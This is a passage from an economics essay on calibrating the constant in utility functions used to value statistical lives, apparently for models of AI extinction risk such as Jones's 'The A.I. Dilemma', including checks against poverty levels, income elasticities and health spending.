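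Opponents object to valuing people differently at all. The R Street Institute, a think tank, describes the view that all lives have equal dignity, regardless of age or health. *Circular A-4* comes close to this in practice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, the circular says that the VSL should not vary by age. It also suggests that agencies report values based on life-years, with a higher value per year for senior citizens. That advice fits Aldy and Viscusi's results for workers up to 62 but contradicts the Medicare study's findings for people over 66.

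The case for adjusting for the number of years lost is stronger than the case for valuing each year of an old person's life at less. A person who dies at 75 loses fewer years than one who dies at 40. But a low payment per year of life may just mean that the person has little money to spare, and in the Medicare data the VSL rises with income.

The same dispute arises over children. In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) adopted guidance, which it later withdrew, that doubled the value of preventing a child's death. Because wage studies leave out children, CPSC's *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024) relied on surveys. In *New CPSC Guidance Will Double the Value We Place on Saving Children's Lives*, Commissioner Trumka welcomed the change and expected other agencies to follow.

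When CPSC withdrew the guidance, it called it double-counting. It cited a public comment's objection that the guidance rested on five articles based on only four surveys. Counting remaining years would support a higher value for children, but less than double the adult value. A child with 70 years left has 1.75 times as many as a 40-year-old with 40 left, and only 1.26 times as many after discounting at 3%.

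Extinction would kill people of all ages, so the calibration needs only an average and can avoid most of this argument.

### A risk that arrives in ten years

Age matters again when the danger lies in the future. Jones (2025) considers a catastrophe ten years away. Someone who is 40 today would then be 50, with 30 years left to lose instead of 40, so Jones scales the $10 million down to $7.5 million. Discounting that over ten years at 1% a year leaves $6.8 million, or roughly 120 times annual consumption, compared with 180 for a risk today. For a catastrophe 20 years away, the same scaling would give $5 million before discounting.

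This shortcut doesn't discount the years within the remaining life. Discounting them at the same 1% would give 127 instead of about 120, and discounting them at 3% would give 113. The discount rate affects this answer less than it affects v because the VSL fixes the total value of the 40 years, and the rate only determines how much of that total falls in the last 30.

The assumption that all years are equally valuable matters more. In Aldy and Viscusi's adjusted estimates, the VSL peaks at 46, so a 50-year-old has about as much at stake, in money, as a 40-year-old. Without the reduction to $7.5 million, the value at stake in ten years would be about 160 times annual consumption.

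## Solving for the constant in the utility function

Americans pay for small chances of an extra year of life at a rate that values the year at about six years' consumption. A few lines of algebra convert this value into utility, in the form of the model's intercept ū. The intercept depends on the curvature γ, the units of consumption and the life expectancy of the people in the model, so two papers can report very different intercepts that imply the same value of being alive.

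### The one-year version

The life-year ratio, v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c), is the value of surviving the coming year, measured in years of consumption, when only that year is at stake. For example, if v = 6 and annual consumption is $40,000, a person would pay $240 to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of losing the year.

In the standard utility function, marginal utility is c^(−γ), so u′(c)c equals c^(1−γ). Dividing both terms of u(c) by this gives

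v(c) = ū × c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ)

In the logarithmic case u′(c)c is 1, and v(c) is simply ū + log c. Turning both formulas around gives the intercept:

ū = (v + 1/(γ−1)) × c^(1−γ), or ū = v − log c if γ = 1

Jones sets c = 1 for today's average American, which makes the last factor disappear. With v = 6, the intercept is 6 for γ = 1, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3.

The intercept ū rises and then falls as γ increases because the consumption term, c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), changes with γ. At c = 1, this term is −1 for γ = 2 and −0.5 for γ = 3, so ū must be 7 and 6.5, respectively, for flow utility today to equal 6. The higher intercept at γ = 2 therefore does not imply a higher value of being alive today.

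| Curvature γ | Consumption term at c = 1 | ū that gives v = 6 | v after consumption doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −4 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 1.01 | −100 | 106 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | −2 | 8 | 9.3 |
| 2 | −1 | 7 | 13 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 6.5 | 25.5 |

The table includes γ = 1.01 because economists often use it in place of logarithmic utility to avoid programming a separate formula. Its intercept is 106, compared with 6 for logarithmic utility, but the two functions behave almost identically when consumption doubles. The size of ū is therefore almost uninformative by itself when γ is near 1.

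The last column shows that the calibration fixes the value of a year of life only at today's consumption. All seven functions give the same value at that level because the economist calibrated them to do so. At higher or lower consumption, their values differ, and only γ determines how.

### Curvature below 1

When γ is below 1, the consumption term is positive, and ū may have to be negative. At v = 6, ū is negative for γ between 5/6 and 1, because consumption alone generates more utility than the evidence implies. For γ below 5/6, consumption generates too little, so ū is positive.

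Without the constant, v is 1/(1−γ) at every level of consumption. Jones works through this case in *Life and Growth*. If the curvature γ is 0.5, a year of life is worth two years' consumption to rich and poor alike, whatever the wage studies find. Matching a ratio of 6 requires γ = 5/6, so an estimate based on risks of death also determines how people in the model save and invest.

Adding a constant corrects v at today's consumption but not in the long run. As consumption grows, the term with ū shrinks and v falls back toward 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.5 and ū = 4, v starts at 6 and falls toward 2, so people would give up a smaller share of their consumption for safety as they get richer.

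### Why the units matter

Setting c = 1 for the average American is only a convenience. Measuring consumption in dollars instead would change the constant but not the implied value of life. With γ = 2, the constant would be 7/40,000, or 0.000175. With logarithmic utility, it would be 6 − log 40,000, or −4.6. This constant is negative because the logarithm of consumption in dollars is 10.6, which is above the required flow utility of 6.

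The intercept therefore depends on γ and the unit, and has to be solved for again when either changes. Jones does this for each curvature he considers. If he had kept ū = 7 throughout, moving from γ = 2 to γ = 1.5 would have lowered v from 6 to 5, and his results would have mixed the effect of curvature with the effect of a lower value of life.

### The lifetime version

The one-year version takes v as given, and v comes from dividing a VSL by a number of years. The alternative is to match the VSL directly to all the utility a person expects from now on. For γ = 2, let consumption start at 1 and grow at rate g, and let r be a combined rate that covers both her impatience and her chance of dying. Adding up her discounted flow utility gives

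∫ e^(−rt) × (ū − e^(−gt)) dt = ū/r − 1/(r + g)

where the integral runs from today onward. Marginal utility is 1 at c = 1, so this is also the VSL, measured in years of current consumption. With growth of 2% and a combined rate of 2%, it comes to

VSL = 50ū − 25

These are the rates in the second model of *The A.I. Dilemma*, for a world without AI. With ū = 7, the formula gives 325 years of consumption, or $13 million at $40,000 a year. But Jones calibrated the model to a VSL of $10 million, so the people in it would pay 30% more for safety than that figure implies.

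The extra $3 million has two main sources. Jones gets his ratio of 6 by spreading the VSL over 40 years, so his VSL is worth 240 years of consumption (the true figure is 250, but he rounded 6.25 down to 6). A person in the model has the equivalent of 50 years left, which raises the total to 300. She also expects to be richer later, which raises it to 325.

To match $10 million, 50ū − 25 must equal 250, so ū is 5.5 and v is 4.5. In the lifetime version, v also changes with the curvature. It is 4 for logarithmic utility and about 4.7 for γ = 3, because with less curvature, more of her VSL reflects the richer years to come. Someone using this version therefore has to recalculate v for each value of γ.

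### Whose discount rate it is

All of this assumes that the combined rate of 2% is the individual's own. In Jones's model it belongs to a social planner, and equals the planner's discount rate minus the birth rate plus the death rate. The birth rate enters because new people add to the welfare the planner cares about. But a worker who demands extra pay for a dangerous job is protecting her own life, which future births don't lengthen.

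Jones sets the death rate at 1% and the other two terms together at 1%. If the birth rate were 1%, the planner's discount rate would be 2%. An equally impatient individual would then have a combined rate of 3%, and ū = 7 would imply a VSL of $8.5 million, which is too low instead of too high.

An Effective Altruism Forum post that explains and extends Jones's paper, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, gives individuals and the planner separate discount rates, so the planner can put more weight on future generations without changing how people discount their own lives. This is cleaner than using a single rate, because lowering a single rate out of concern for the distant future also makes everyone alive today more patient, which raises their VSL unless ū is solved again.

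Assuming a constant death rate also causes problems. A 1% chance of dying each year implies an average of 100 more years of life at any age, but a real 40-year-old can expect about 40. The table shows the results under each assumption for γ = 2 and consumption of $40,000.

| Remaining life | VSL implied by ū = 7 | ū that matches $10 million | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years, no discounting or growth | $9.6 million | 7.25 | 6.25 |
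| Combined rate of 2%, growth of 2% | $13.0 million | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Combined rate of 3%, growth of 2% | $8.5 million | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| 40 years discounted at 1%, growth of 2% | $8.3 million | 8.3 | 7.3 |

Hall and Jones use people's saving as evidence of how impatient they are. If people with γ = 2 can earn 6% on their savings and let their consumption grow by 2.08% a year, they must discount the future by about 1.7% a year, before counting the risk of death. Using that rate for a 40-year life would raise v to about 8.4.

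For a model of extinction, the ratio of 7.3 is easier to defend than 4.5. Such a model mostly adds up years of life, so the value of a year has to be right, and the VSL evidence comes from people with ordinary lifespans. The lower ratio makes sense if the people in the model choose how much to pay for their own safety. These people have unrealistically long lives to protect, so each year has to be worth less for them to pay what real people pay. Jones's 6 lies between the two and is a reasonable default, though it isn't exact for either problem.

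### How published models set the constant

Economists first needed the constant for questions unrelated to extinction. In *The Quantity and Quality of Life and the Evolution of World Inequality*, Becker, Philipson and Soares (2003) asked whether the gap between rich and poor countries had narrowed once longer lives counted as a gain. They used a curvature of 0.8 and took an elasticity of 0.346 from research on the value of life, meaning that a 1% rise in consumption raises flow utility by 0.346%. This elasticity is the inverse of v, so it implies a life-year ratio of 2.9.

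With γ = 0.8 and no constant, the ratio would be 5, which is too high, so the constant had to be negative. Becker and colleagues put it at −16.2, measuring consumption in dollars, with American consumption at about $26,000. If consumption is instead measured so that c = 1 at the American level, the same preferences give a constant of −2.1.

Hall and Jones matched a $3 million value of life for people aged 35–39 and got an intercept of 26.00. Targets of $4 million and $5 million gave 34.35 and 42.70. Each extra million adds 8.35 because the intercept is a linear function of the VSL in the lifetime version.

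Hall and Jones's intercept of 26 isn't comparable to Jones's 7, even though both go with γ = 2. Their model runs in five-year periods, and its value of a life includes what the person produces, minus what she consumes and spends on health. Hall and Jones also tried a version in which health makes life more pleasant as well as longer. The intercept rose to 66.27, but the value of life was still $3 million. The health term they added has a curvature of 1.051, so the term is a large negative number, for the same reason that the consumption term is −100 when γ = 1.01, and the intercept has to offset it.

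The calibration most similar to Jones's is in *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow 2010), which compares living standards across countries and uses ū to value differences in life expectancy. For instance, the French live almost three years longer than Americans, which adds about 15% to France's measured welfare. Jones and Klenow use logarithmic utility, set US consumption per person in 2007 to 1, and choose ū so that a 40-year-old's remaining life is worth $6 million. They discount by about 1% a year, let consumption grow by 2%, and use actual survival rates at each age, which avoids the problem of the 100-year lifespan. This gives ū = 5.00.

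The intercept of 5 is the flow utility of someone who consumes 1 and never works. The life-year ratio is lower for people who work, because the utility function also subtracts something for time spent working. Americans aged 25 to 55 work about a third of their waking hours on average, which lowers their flow utility by 0.84. Someone who works that much and consumes 1 therefore has a flow utility, and a life-year ratio, of about 4.2.

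The calibrated model in *Appendix for "Beyond GDP?"* (Jones and Klenow, 2016) values an American 40-year-old's remaining life at 170 years of consumption. The corresponding input in *The A.I. Dilemma* is 250 years, mostly because it uses a higher VSL. In Jones and Klenow's baseline, welfare relative to the United States differs from relative income by 35% in the median country. This difference falls to 30% with a VSL target of $5 million and rises to 40% with a target of $7 million.

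| Model | Curvature | What the constant has to match | Published constant | Unit of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 0.8 | v of 2.9 | −16.2 | Dollars a year |
| Hall and Jones | 2 | $3 million at ages 35–39 | 26.00 | Consumption in five-year periods |
| Jones and Klenow | 1 | $6 million at age 40 | 5.00 | US average in 2007 = 1 |
| Jones | 1, 2 or 3 | v of 6 | 6, 7 or 6.5 | US average today = 1 |

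### Common errors

A good way to catch mistakes is to check that the finished model reproduces the payment used to calibrate it. A person with a VSL of $10 million should pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. In the lifetime version with ū = 5.5, her remaining life is worth 250 units, so the risk lowers her expected utility by 0.0025 units, which is equivalent to 0.25% of a year's consumption, or $100. With ū = 7, she would pay $130 instead of $100.

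Mixing up units produces the largest errors, but they aren't always obvious. Suppose someone uses the intercept calibrated for c = 1 but enters consumption as 40,000. With γ = 2, v is 279,999, which is clearly wrong. With logarithmic utility, v is 16.6, which is high but not absurd, and the only sign of the error is that 40 such years imply a VSL of about $27 million.

A similar error can occur when someone updates the data. If c = 1 means $40,000 and consumption is now $56,000, then c is 1.4. Keeping ū = 7 and γ = 2 raises v to 8.8 and the VSL to nearly $20 million. The model then implies that the value of life has grown much faster than consumption. That might be true, but the calibration no longer matches a VSL of $10 million.

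Some economists subtract 1/(1−γ) from the utility function, as Jones and Klenow do when they try curvatures above 1. This makes the consumption term zero at c = 1 for every γ, so the intercept equals v. If someone takes an intercept of 6 from a paper that uses this form and puts it in the standard form, the ratio is 5 with γ = 2 and −94 with γ = 1.01. A negative ratio means that everyone in the model prefers death to being alive.

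In a model with five-year periods, the VSL is measured in units of five years' consumption. If a person has eight periods left and each is worth 6 times the consumption in that period, the VSL is 48 units. That equals 240 years' consumption, or $9.6 million at $40,000 a year. Treating the 48 units as single years of consumption gives $1.9 million. Raising ū to bring that figure up to $10 million would hide the mistake and overstate the value of each year of life by a factor of about five.

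Some errors don't show up at today's consumption, c = 1. In Excel, the function LOG uses base 10 by default, while the model uses the natural logarithm, LN. Both are zero at c = 1, so v is 6 either way. At c = 2, the correct ratio is 6.69, but LOG gives 6.30.

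## Checking the consumption level at which life becomes worse than death

The calibration matches the value of a year of life at average American consumption, but as consumption falls below that level, flow utility eventually reaches zero. In the model, life at that point is as good as death, and life at any lower consumption is worse. Finding this zero-utility level is a quick way to check whether the utility function makes sense for people poorer than the average American.

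With c = 1 for the average American, the intercept that matches a life-year ratio of v is ū = v + 1/(γ−1). Putting this into u(c) = 0 and solving for c gives

zero-utility consumption = [1 + (γ−1)v]^(−1/(γ−1)), or e^(−v) if γ = 1

With γ = 2 and v = 6, life becomes worse than death at one-seventh of average consumption. A higher v lowers this level because the average person has more utility to lose before reaching zero. A higher γ (more curvature) raises it because utility drops faster as consumption falls.

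| Curvature γ | Share of average consumption | Dollars a year, if the average is $40,000 | Dollars a day | People living below it, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | $99 | $0.27 | Almost nobody |
| 1.5 | 6.25% | $2,500 | $6.85 | 3 billion |
| 2 | 14.3% | $5,714 | $15.66 | More than 5 billion |
| 3 | 27.7% | $11,094 | $30.39 | More than 6 billion |

For comparison, roughly 800 million people live below the World Bank's international poverty line of $3.00 a day, or about $1,100 a year, which already allows for lower prices in poor countries. The headcounts in the table are rough extrapolations from the World Bank's finding that about half of humanity lives on less than $8.30 a day. They are probably somewhat too high, because household surveys miss some of the consumption included in the American average, such as health care that employers or governments pay for. But correcting for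 this would not make the bottom two rows plausible. With γ = 3, the calibration implies that even an American family of four that spends $44,000 a year would be better off dead.

More recent American data make the problem worse. With consumption of $56,000 and a VSL of $10 million, v is about 4.5, and the zero-utility level for γ = 2 rises to about $10,200. With DOT's VSL of $13.2 million, the level is about $8,100.

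### Whole regions and past generations

Averages for whole regions show the same thing. Elías, in *La Salud como Capital Humano Parte 2*, reproduces figures for GDP per person from the published version of Becker, Philipson and Soares's paper on world inequality. In 2000, GDP per person was $32,880 in North America, $2,346 in South Asia and $1,573 in sub-Saharan Africa. One-seventh of the North American figure is about $4,700, so with γ = 2 the average person in both of the poorer regions was better off dead. With γ = 3 the threshold is about $9,100, which is above the averages for East Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, and above the world average of $7,236. (Growth since 2000 has moved many people in Asia above these thresholds.)

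The results for earlier generations are just as strange. Jones notes that American GDP per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. If consumption grew by the same factor, the average American in 1870 had a flow utility of 7 − 18 = −11 with γ = 2. Assuming steady growth of 2% a year, the average American's life became better than death in about 1925 with γ = 2 and around 1960 with γ = 3.

Utility also has no lower limit when γ is 1 or more. Jones puts American living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries, where the corresponding level is $800 a year. With γ = 2, a year at that level has a utility of 7 − 50 = −43, enough to cancel out seven years of average American life. With γ = 3, it would cancel out about 200 years. Logarithmic utility gives 6 − log 50, or about 2.1, which is much lower than the average American's 6 but still positive.

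These results conflict with how poor people behave. They go to great lengths to stay alive, and researchers who ask them about paying for safety find that they value it. The prediction that their VSL is negative is therefore false.

### Whether the level is low enough to ignore

Jones noticed the issue long before he wrote about AI. In a footnote to the 2010 draft of *Life and Growth*, he acknowledged that people below some level of consumption would prefer death, but called that level "very low for plausible parameter values" and said he could ignore it. He repeated the claim in the 2013 version.

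He is right if utility is logarithmic, since almost nobody lives on $100 a year, but wrong if γ = 2. To bring the zero-utility level down to the international poverty line with γ = 2, v would have to be about 35. That implies a VSL of around $57 million, more than twice any estimate used by an American agency. If v stays at 6, γ can be no more than about 1.26.

*Life and Growth* can ignore the zero-utility level for a better reason. The paper is about what happens as a society gets richer, and a society that starts above that level and keeps growing never falls to it. So the footnote's conclusion can hold for the paper's question even though the footnote's reason is wrong. The better reason doesn't apply to a model that includes everyone alive today.

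### Rosen's gamble

The 2010 footnote also mentions that people below the level would "randomize between zero consumption and some higher value." The idea comes from Rosen and applies to more people than the footnote suggests.

Suppose each person in a group has enough wealth to consume $4,000 a year. With γ = 2, their flow utility is 7 − 10 = −3. They could hold a lottery in which 65% of them die and the survivors divide all the wealth. Each survivor could then consume about $11,400 a year, which has a utility of 3.5. The expected utility of entering the lottery is 0.35 × 3.5, or about 1.2, which is better than both −3 and the zero they would get from certain death.

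People who prefer life to death can also want to enter a lottery that risks death. Someone who consumes $8,000 a year has a flow utility of 2. Suppose a lottery gives her a 30% chance of death and a 70% chance of surviving and consuming $11,400 a year, which has a flow utility of 3.5. Her expected utility from the lottery is 0.7 × 3.5 = 2.45, which is more than 2, so she should enter.

We can find where this stops by considering a lottery that kills 1% of the group and so raises the survivors' consumption by about 1%. The risk of death lowers everyone's expected utility by 1% of u(c), and the extra consumption raises it by about 1% of u′(c)c. Each person therefore gains whenever u(c) is less than u′(c)c, that is, when v is less than 1. With the standard utility function, v reaches 1 when consumption is γ^(1/(γ−1)) times the level at which utility is zero, or e times that level in the logarithmic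 case. The thresholds are therefore about $270 for γ = 1, $11,400 for γ = 2 and $19,200 for γ = 3.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones cites Rosen for the view that v must be at least one, because a person would surely give up her consumption to keep that same consumption. By that standard, his calibration with γ = 2 fails for everyone who consumes less than $11,400.

Rosen's lottery depends on the survivors inheriting something. Wages disappear when the worker dies, so people who live entirely on their wages have nothing to divide up. For them, Rosen's condition for wanting more risk is that flow utility is negative, and the threshold falls back to the zero-utility level. Most poor people live mainly on what they earn, so this lower threshold is the relevant one for them. Rosen also notes that losers would have a reason to back out, so the lottery would need a way to hold them to it.

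This result is more useful as a warning about the model, since few people would think it describes what the poor want. The warning matters because an AI that might either kill everyone or make them rich is a lottery of the same form.

### How studies of poor countries avoid the problem

Economists who compare welfare across countries have to check for negative utility, because they need to count longer lives in poor countries as a benefit. In Becker and colleagues' model, which has a curvature of 0.8, flow utility reaches zero at a little over $350 a year, or about 1.4% of American consumption. The lowest regional average in the figures that Elías reproduces is South Asia's $892 in 1960, so an extra year of life had positive value in every region.

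This greatly affects their results. In the poorer half of countries, life expectancy rose from 41 years in 1960 to 64 in 2000, and Becker and colleagues valued the gain at $1,456 of annual income per person. GDP per person in these countries was only $3,092 in 2000, so with γ = 2 and v = 6, the same 23 years would have counted as a loss.

The reason is low curvature rather than a high value of life. Their life-year ratio is only 2.9, less than half of Jones's. With γ = 2, that ratio would put the zero-utility level at about a quarter of average American consumption.

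Jones and Klenow find that low life expectancy puts many African countries further behind than their incomes suggest. Their logarithmic utility function mostly keeps flow utility positive. With their intercept of 5, flow utility reaches zero at 0.7% of average American consumption for someone who never works, and at about 1.6% for someone who works as much as Americans do. People in the least developed countries consume 2%, just above that second level, so an extra year of life there has very little value in the model. A poor person in one of those countries could easily consume so little that the model counts their life as worse than death.

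### Possible repairs

Lowering the curvature γ is the simplest fix, but it also changes how much extinction risk from AI is acceptable. With v = 6, γ has to be below about 1.2 for a person at one-fiftieth of American consumption to have positive utility. In the second model of *The A.I. Dilemma*, with growth of 10% a year and no change in mortality, lowering γ from 2 to 1.2 raises the largest acceptable risk from about 5% to about 20%. The formula's implausible results for poor people are also not enough reason to set aside the evidence for γ = 2.

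Another option is to calibrate separately for each country or income group. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) does something like this by combining logarithmic utility with the assumption that a year of healthy life today is worth 2 log points to everyone, whatever their income. Under this assumption, nobody alive now has negative utility. The 2 points happen to be close to the 2.1 that Jones's logarithmic calibration gives for the poorest countries, but they are only a third of what it gives for Americans.

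Separate calibration works less well when γ is above 1. Suppose an economist sets v = 6 for people at one-fiftieth of American consumption and keeps γ = 2. The intercept for these people has to be 350, so their flow utility is 350 − 50 = 300, compared with 6 for the average American. Adding up utilities would then make one poor person's life count for as much as 50 American lives. The economist could rescale everyone's utility so that each life counts equally, but should present this as an ethical choice, because payments for safety provide no evidence about how to compare one person's utility with another's.

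A floor at zero keeps utility from going negative. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models the decision to deploy transformative AI, requires flow utility to be non-negative and interprets this as consumption above a minimum subsistence threshold. This is reasonable if the model has one representative person who is safely above the threshold. If the model includes people below it, the floor sets their utility to zero, so their deaths count as no loss. Raising someone's consumption from $1,000 to $5,000 also adds no utility if both levels are below the threshold.

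Rosen's lottery suggests a gentler floor, in which a straight line replaces the bottom of the curve from zero up to the consumption level where v = 1. Everyone with any consumption then has positive utility, but a person on $800 a year has only about 4% of the average American's utility. An extra dollar is also worth the same to her as to someone on $8,000, even though the curve is meant to make a dollar worth more to poorer people.

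Changing the functional form looks more promising. For example, flow utility could be 6 + log c below the American average and 7 − 1/c above it. Both formulas give a utility of 6 and a marginal utility of 1 at c = 1, so the two pieces join smoothly. The zero-utility level is $100 a year, as in the logarithmic case, but utility is still limited to 7. For an average American whose consumption only rises, the results are the same as with γ = 2.

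This function's weakness is that nothing in the data supports a change in curvature exactly at today's American average. But it shows that economists can reject the absurd conclusions about poor people and still keep the conclusions about AI for rich people.

### When the problem matters for AI

The formula's behavior below c = 1/7 doesn't affect Jones's main results, because they describe an average person who starts at c = 1 and gets richer. It also has little effect on a model of what the United States should pay to protect its own residents, if the model uses average consumption.

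Adding up utility across the world's population can make much larger risks acceptable. Suppose AI would either kill everyone or immediately raise consumption without limit, and that there would be no growth without it. With γ = 2, the average American should accept a risk of up to one in seven, since her utility would rise from 6 to 7. Now add one person who consumes $4,000 a year and has a utility of −3. Their combined utility is 3 today and would be 14 if AI succeeded, so the acceptable risk rises to 79%. With three such people for every American, the total today is −3, so a planner who maximized total utility would prefer certain extinction to the status quo.

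The function joined at c = 1 gives 31% for the pair. Some increase makes sense, because poorer people gain more from growth, and Jones expects them to be more willing to gamble. The rest of the increase to 79% comes from treating a poor person's life as a harm that extinction would end.

Using world averages makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it. If average world consumption were $12,000 a year and v were 6, the zero-utility level with γ = 2 would be about $1,700 a year, still above the poverty line. The same function would imply a VSL of about $36 million for an American consuming $40,000 a year, so it would no longer fit the American evidence.

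This threshold also affects scenarios in which people become poorer, even in a model of the United States alone. If AI took most people's jobs and left some of them with $4,000 a year, the utility of those people would fall from 6 to −3. The model would count that as one and a half times as bad as killing them. It would also count a collapse that left survivors at the living standards of the poorest countries as far worse than extinction, which implies that people shouldn't try to survive it.

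A similar difficulty arises when a measure of growth counts additional people as well as higher consumption, as *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025) does. The paper multiplies population growth by a value-of-life factor, which averages nearly 3 across countries since 1960, and finds that population increases contributed a large part of the growth in welfare. In a country at 5% of American consumption, the calibration with γ = 2 and v = 6 would make that factor −0.65, so each 1% increase in population would lower measured welfare by 0.65%. Any AI model that counts future births in poor countries needs a utility function that is positive at their consumption levels.

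## Checking against health spending and the effect of income

A utility function that is inaccurate at low incomes may also misstate how rising incomes affect the value of a life-year. In the model, how fast that value grows with income depends on the curvature γ. Economists have estimated this rate from wages and surveys, and it should also affect the share of income that people spend on health.

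The usual measure of how income affects the VSL is its income elasticity, the percentage change in the VSL that goes with a 1% change in income. If the elasticity is 1, the VSL changes in proportion to income and the life-year ratio v stays constant.

### What the calibrated function predicts

A life-year is worth u(c)/u′(c) in money. When consumption rises by 1%, the percentage change in this fraction is the change in the top minus the change in the bottom:

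elasticity = u′(c)c/u(c) − u″(c)c/u′(c)

= 1/v + γ

The first term is 1/v by the definition of v. The second is γ because marginal utility, c^(−γ), falls by γ% when c rises by 1%. At v = 6, the elasticity is therefore about 1.2 for γ = 1, 2.2 for γ = 2 and 3.2 for γ = 3. The VSL has the same elasticity if remaining years stay fixed.

This is mostly a test of γ. With γ = 2, halving v from 6 to 3 raises the elasticity only from 2.17 to 2.33, so a bad estimate of the VSL barely affects the prediction.

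If γ is 1 or more, the elasticity is above 1 wherever life is better than death. An elasticity of exactly 1 at v = 6 would require a γ of 5/6, the case in which the function needs no constant, and an elasticity of 0.55 would require a γ of about 0.4. Other utility functions have the same difficulty. Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2022) explain in *Is Survival a Luxury Good?* that standard theory puts the elasticity above a person's aversion to financial risk, which is γ in this model, although the elasticity can be lower if people can change their working hours.

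### Comparisons between people

Most estimates of how VSL changes with income come from comparing richer and poorer groups. In 2003, Viscusi and Aldy reviewed more than 60 studies of extra pay for fatal risks, from ten countries, and found that studies of richer workers report higher VSLs, but with an income elasticity of only about 0.5 to 0.6. If that is right, doubling a person's income raises her VSL by only about 40 to 50 percent, and v falls as she gets richer.

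Later meta-analyses find higher elasticities in poorer places. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, attribute much of the difference between American and foreign estimates to this. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The income elasticity of global values of a statistical life*, used surveys instead of wages and, according to Hammitt and colleagues, estimated an elasticity of about 1.0 for lower-income countries and 0.55 for higher-income ones. The calibrated function also has a higher elasticity for poorer people, because v is lower for them, so 1/v is higher. But that elasticity doesn't fall to 0.55 for anyone unless γ is well below 1.

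Researchers can also compare the answers of richer and poorer respondents within one survey, which usually gives an elasticity between 0.1 and 0.6. One exception in the review by Hammitt and colleagues is a 2010 study of American wages by Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak, which found a higher elasticity. It was about 1.4 overall, falling from 2.2 in the lowest income group to 1.2 in the highest.

Government agencies mostly use an income elasticity near the middle of the range. The US transportation and health departments and the OECD all in effect use about 1. The EPA was using 0.4 in the early 2000s.

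### Comparisons over time

Following one country as it grows gives much higher income elasticities of the VSL. *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980* (Costa and Kahn, 2003) matches full-time male workers aged 18 to 45 in five American censuses to the rate of fatal accidents in their industry, and estimates the extra pay for risk separately for each census. The VSL rose from about $1 million in 1940 to $4–5 million in 1980, in 1990 dollars. Compared with the growth of national income per person, this gives an elasticity of 1.5 if the regression uses the logarithm of the wage, or 1.7 if it uses the wage itself.

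These elasticities come from only five points in time, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower one runs from 0.9 to 2.1. Costa and Kahn had no consistent data on non-fatal injuries, which tend to be common in the industries where deaths are common. When they controlled for injuries in 1980, their estimate of the extra pay for fatal risk fell by about a quarter. They still think the trend they estimated is a lower bound, partly because injuries were more common in 1940 and so inflated the early estimates more.

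Hammitt, Liu and Liu estimated the VSL in Taiwan for every year from 1982 to 1997, using data on more than 10,000 workers a year. The VSL rose about fivefold while household earnings rose by 60%, which implies an income elasticity of 4 or more. The elasticity falls to between 2.4 and 3.0 when income is measured by GDP per person, which rose much faster.

They don't believe these numbers, because a worker's measured VSL depends on which job she picks, and workers moved into safer jobs as Taiwan got richer. To correct for this, they predicted each worker's job risk from characteristics such as age and education, calculated her VSL from that year's relationship between wages and risk, and compared these individual VSLs with household income. The elasticity fell to between 0.65 and 0.91.

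The correction addresses a real problem, but its method partly builds in a low elasticity. The wage equation is logarithmic, so among workers in the same year, the VSL is proportional to the predicted wage and an elasticity far above 1 is unlikely. The correction also leaves most of the growth in the VSL to causes other than income. With an elasticity of 0.9, a 60% rise in income makes the VSL about 1.5 times as high, and changes in age, education and job risk have to account for the rest of a fivefold increase.

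There are good reasons for the two kinds of comparison to differ. When a whole country gets richer, people also live longer, retire more comfortably and get new things to buy, and a simple comparison over time attributes the effects of all these changes to income. In the United States, the chance of dying within a year at age 65 fell from 3% in 1940 to 2% in 1980, which gave young workers more to lose by dying early. Growing industries may also be both safer and more promising, in which case old, dangerous industries have to pay extra, for reasons unrelated to risk, to keep their workers.

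Comparisons between people can instead bias the estimated elasticity toward zero, because a survey records one year's income, which may be unusually high or low. In a model of AI-driven growth everyone gets richer together, so I expect evidence from changes over time to be more relevant, provided it doesn't mostly reflect longer lives.

The function's elasticity also changes as people get richer, so the table uses the whole function rather than comparing today's elasticity with data from 1940. It sets v = 6 today and assumes that consumption per American grew 2.5-fold from 1940 to 1980 and 2.5-fold again since then. The last row gives the estimates, which for the years since 1980 rely on *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026). That paper joins Costa and Kahn's series to the Department of Transportation's VSL for 2024 and finds that the VSL grew only 0.4% a year after inflation.

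| Curvature γ | Growth in the value of life, 1940–1980 | Growth since 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0-fold | 3.0-fold |
| 1.25 | 4.2-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 1.5 | 6.4-fold | 4.9-fold |
| 2 | 37-fold | 8.3-fold |
| 3 | Negative value in 1940 | 28-fold |
| Estimates | 4- to 5-fold | 1.2-fold |

With γ = 2, the average American of 1940 had a v of 0.12, barely above the zero-utility level, so almost any growth looks enormous. Costa and Kahn's data fit a γ of about 1.3. The years since 1980 don't fit any row, but that comparison sets estimates for young men against an official figure for all workers, and part of the gap may come from the change of method. Over the whole period, the VSL grew about as fast as consumption.

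### Why richer societies might spend more on health

Health care took 5.2% of American spending in 1950 and 15.4% in 2000. In the simplest version of Hall and Jones's model, a person divides her income between consumption c and health spending h. Her lifetime utility is her life expectancy multiplied by u(c). Suppose that 1% more health spending raises life expectancy by η%. A 1% rise in consumption raises u(c) by 1/v%, so at the best division of her income

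h/c = η × v

If v rises with income and η stays the same, the best share of income to spend on health also rises. Suppose a society with v = 6 spends 18% of its income on health. After its other consumption doubles, the best share is 20% with γ = 1, 32% with γ = 2 and 48% with γ = 3.

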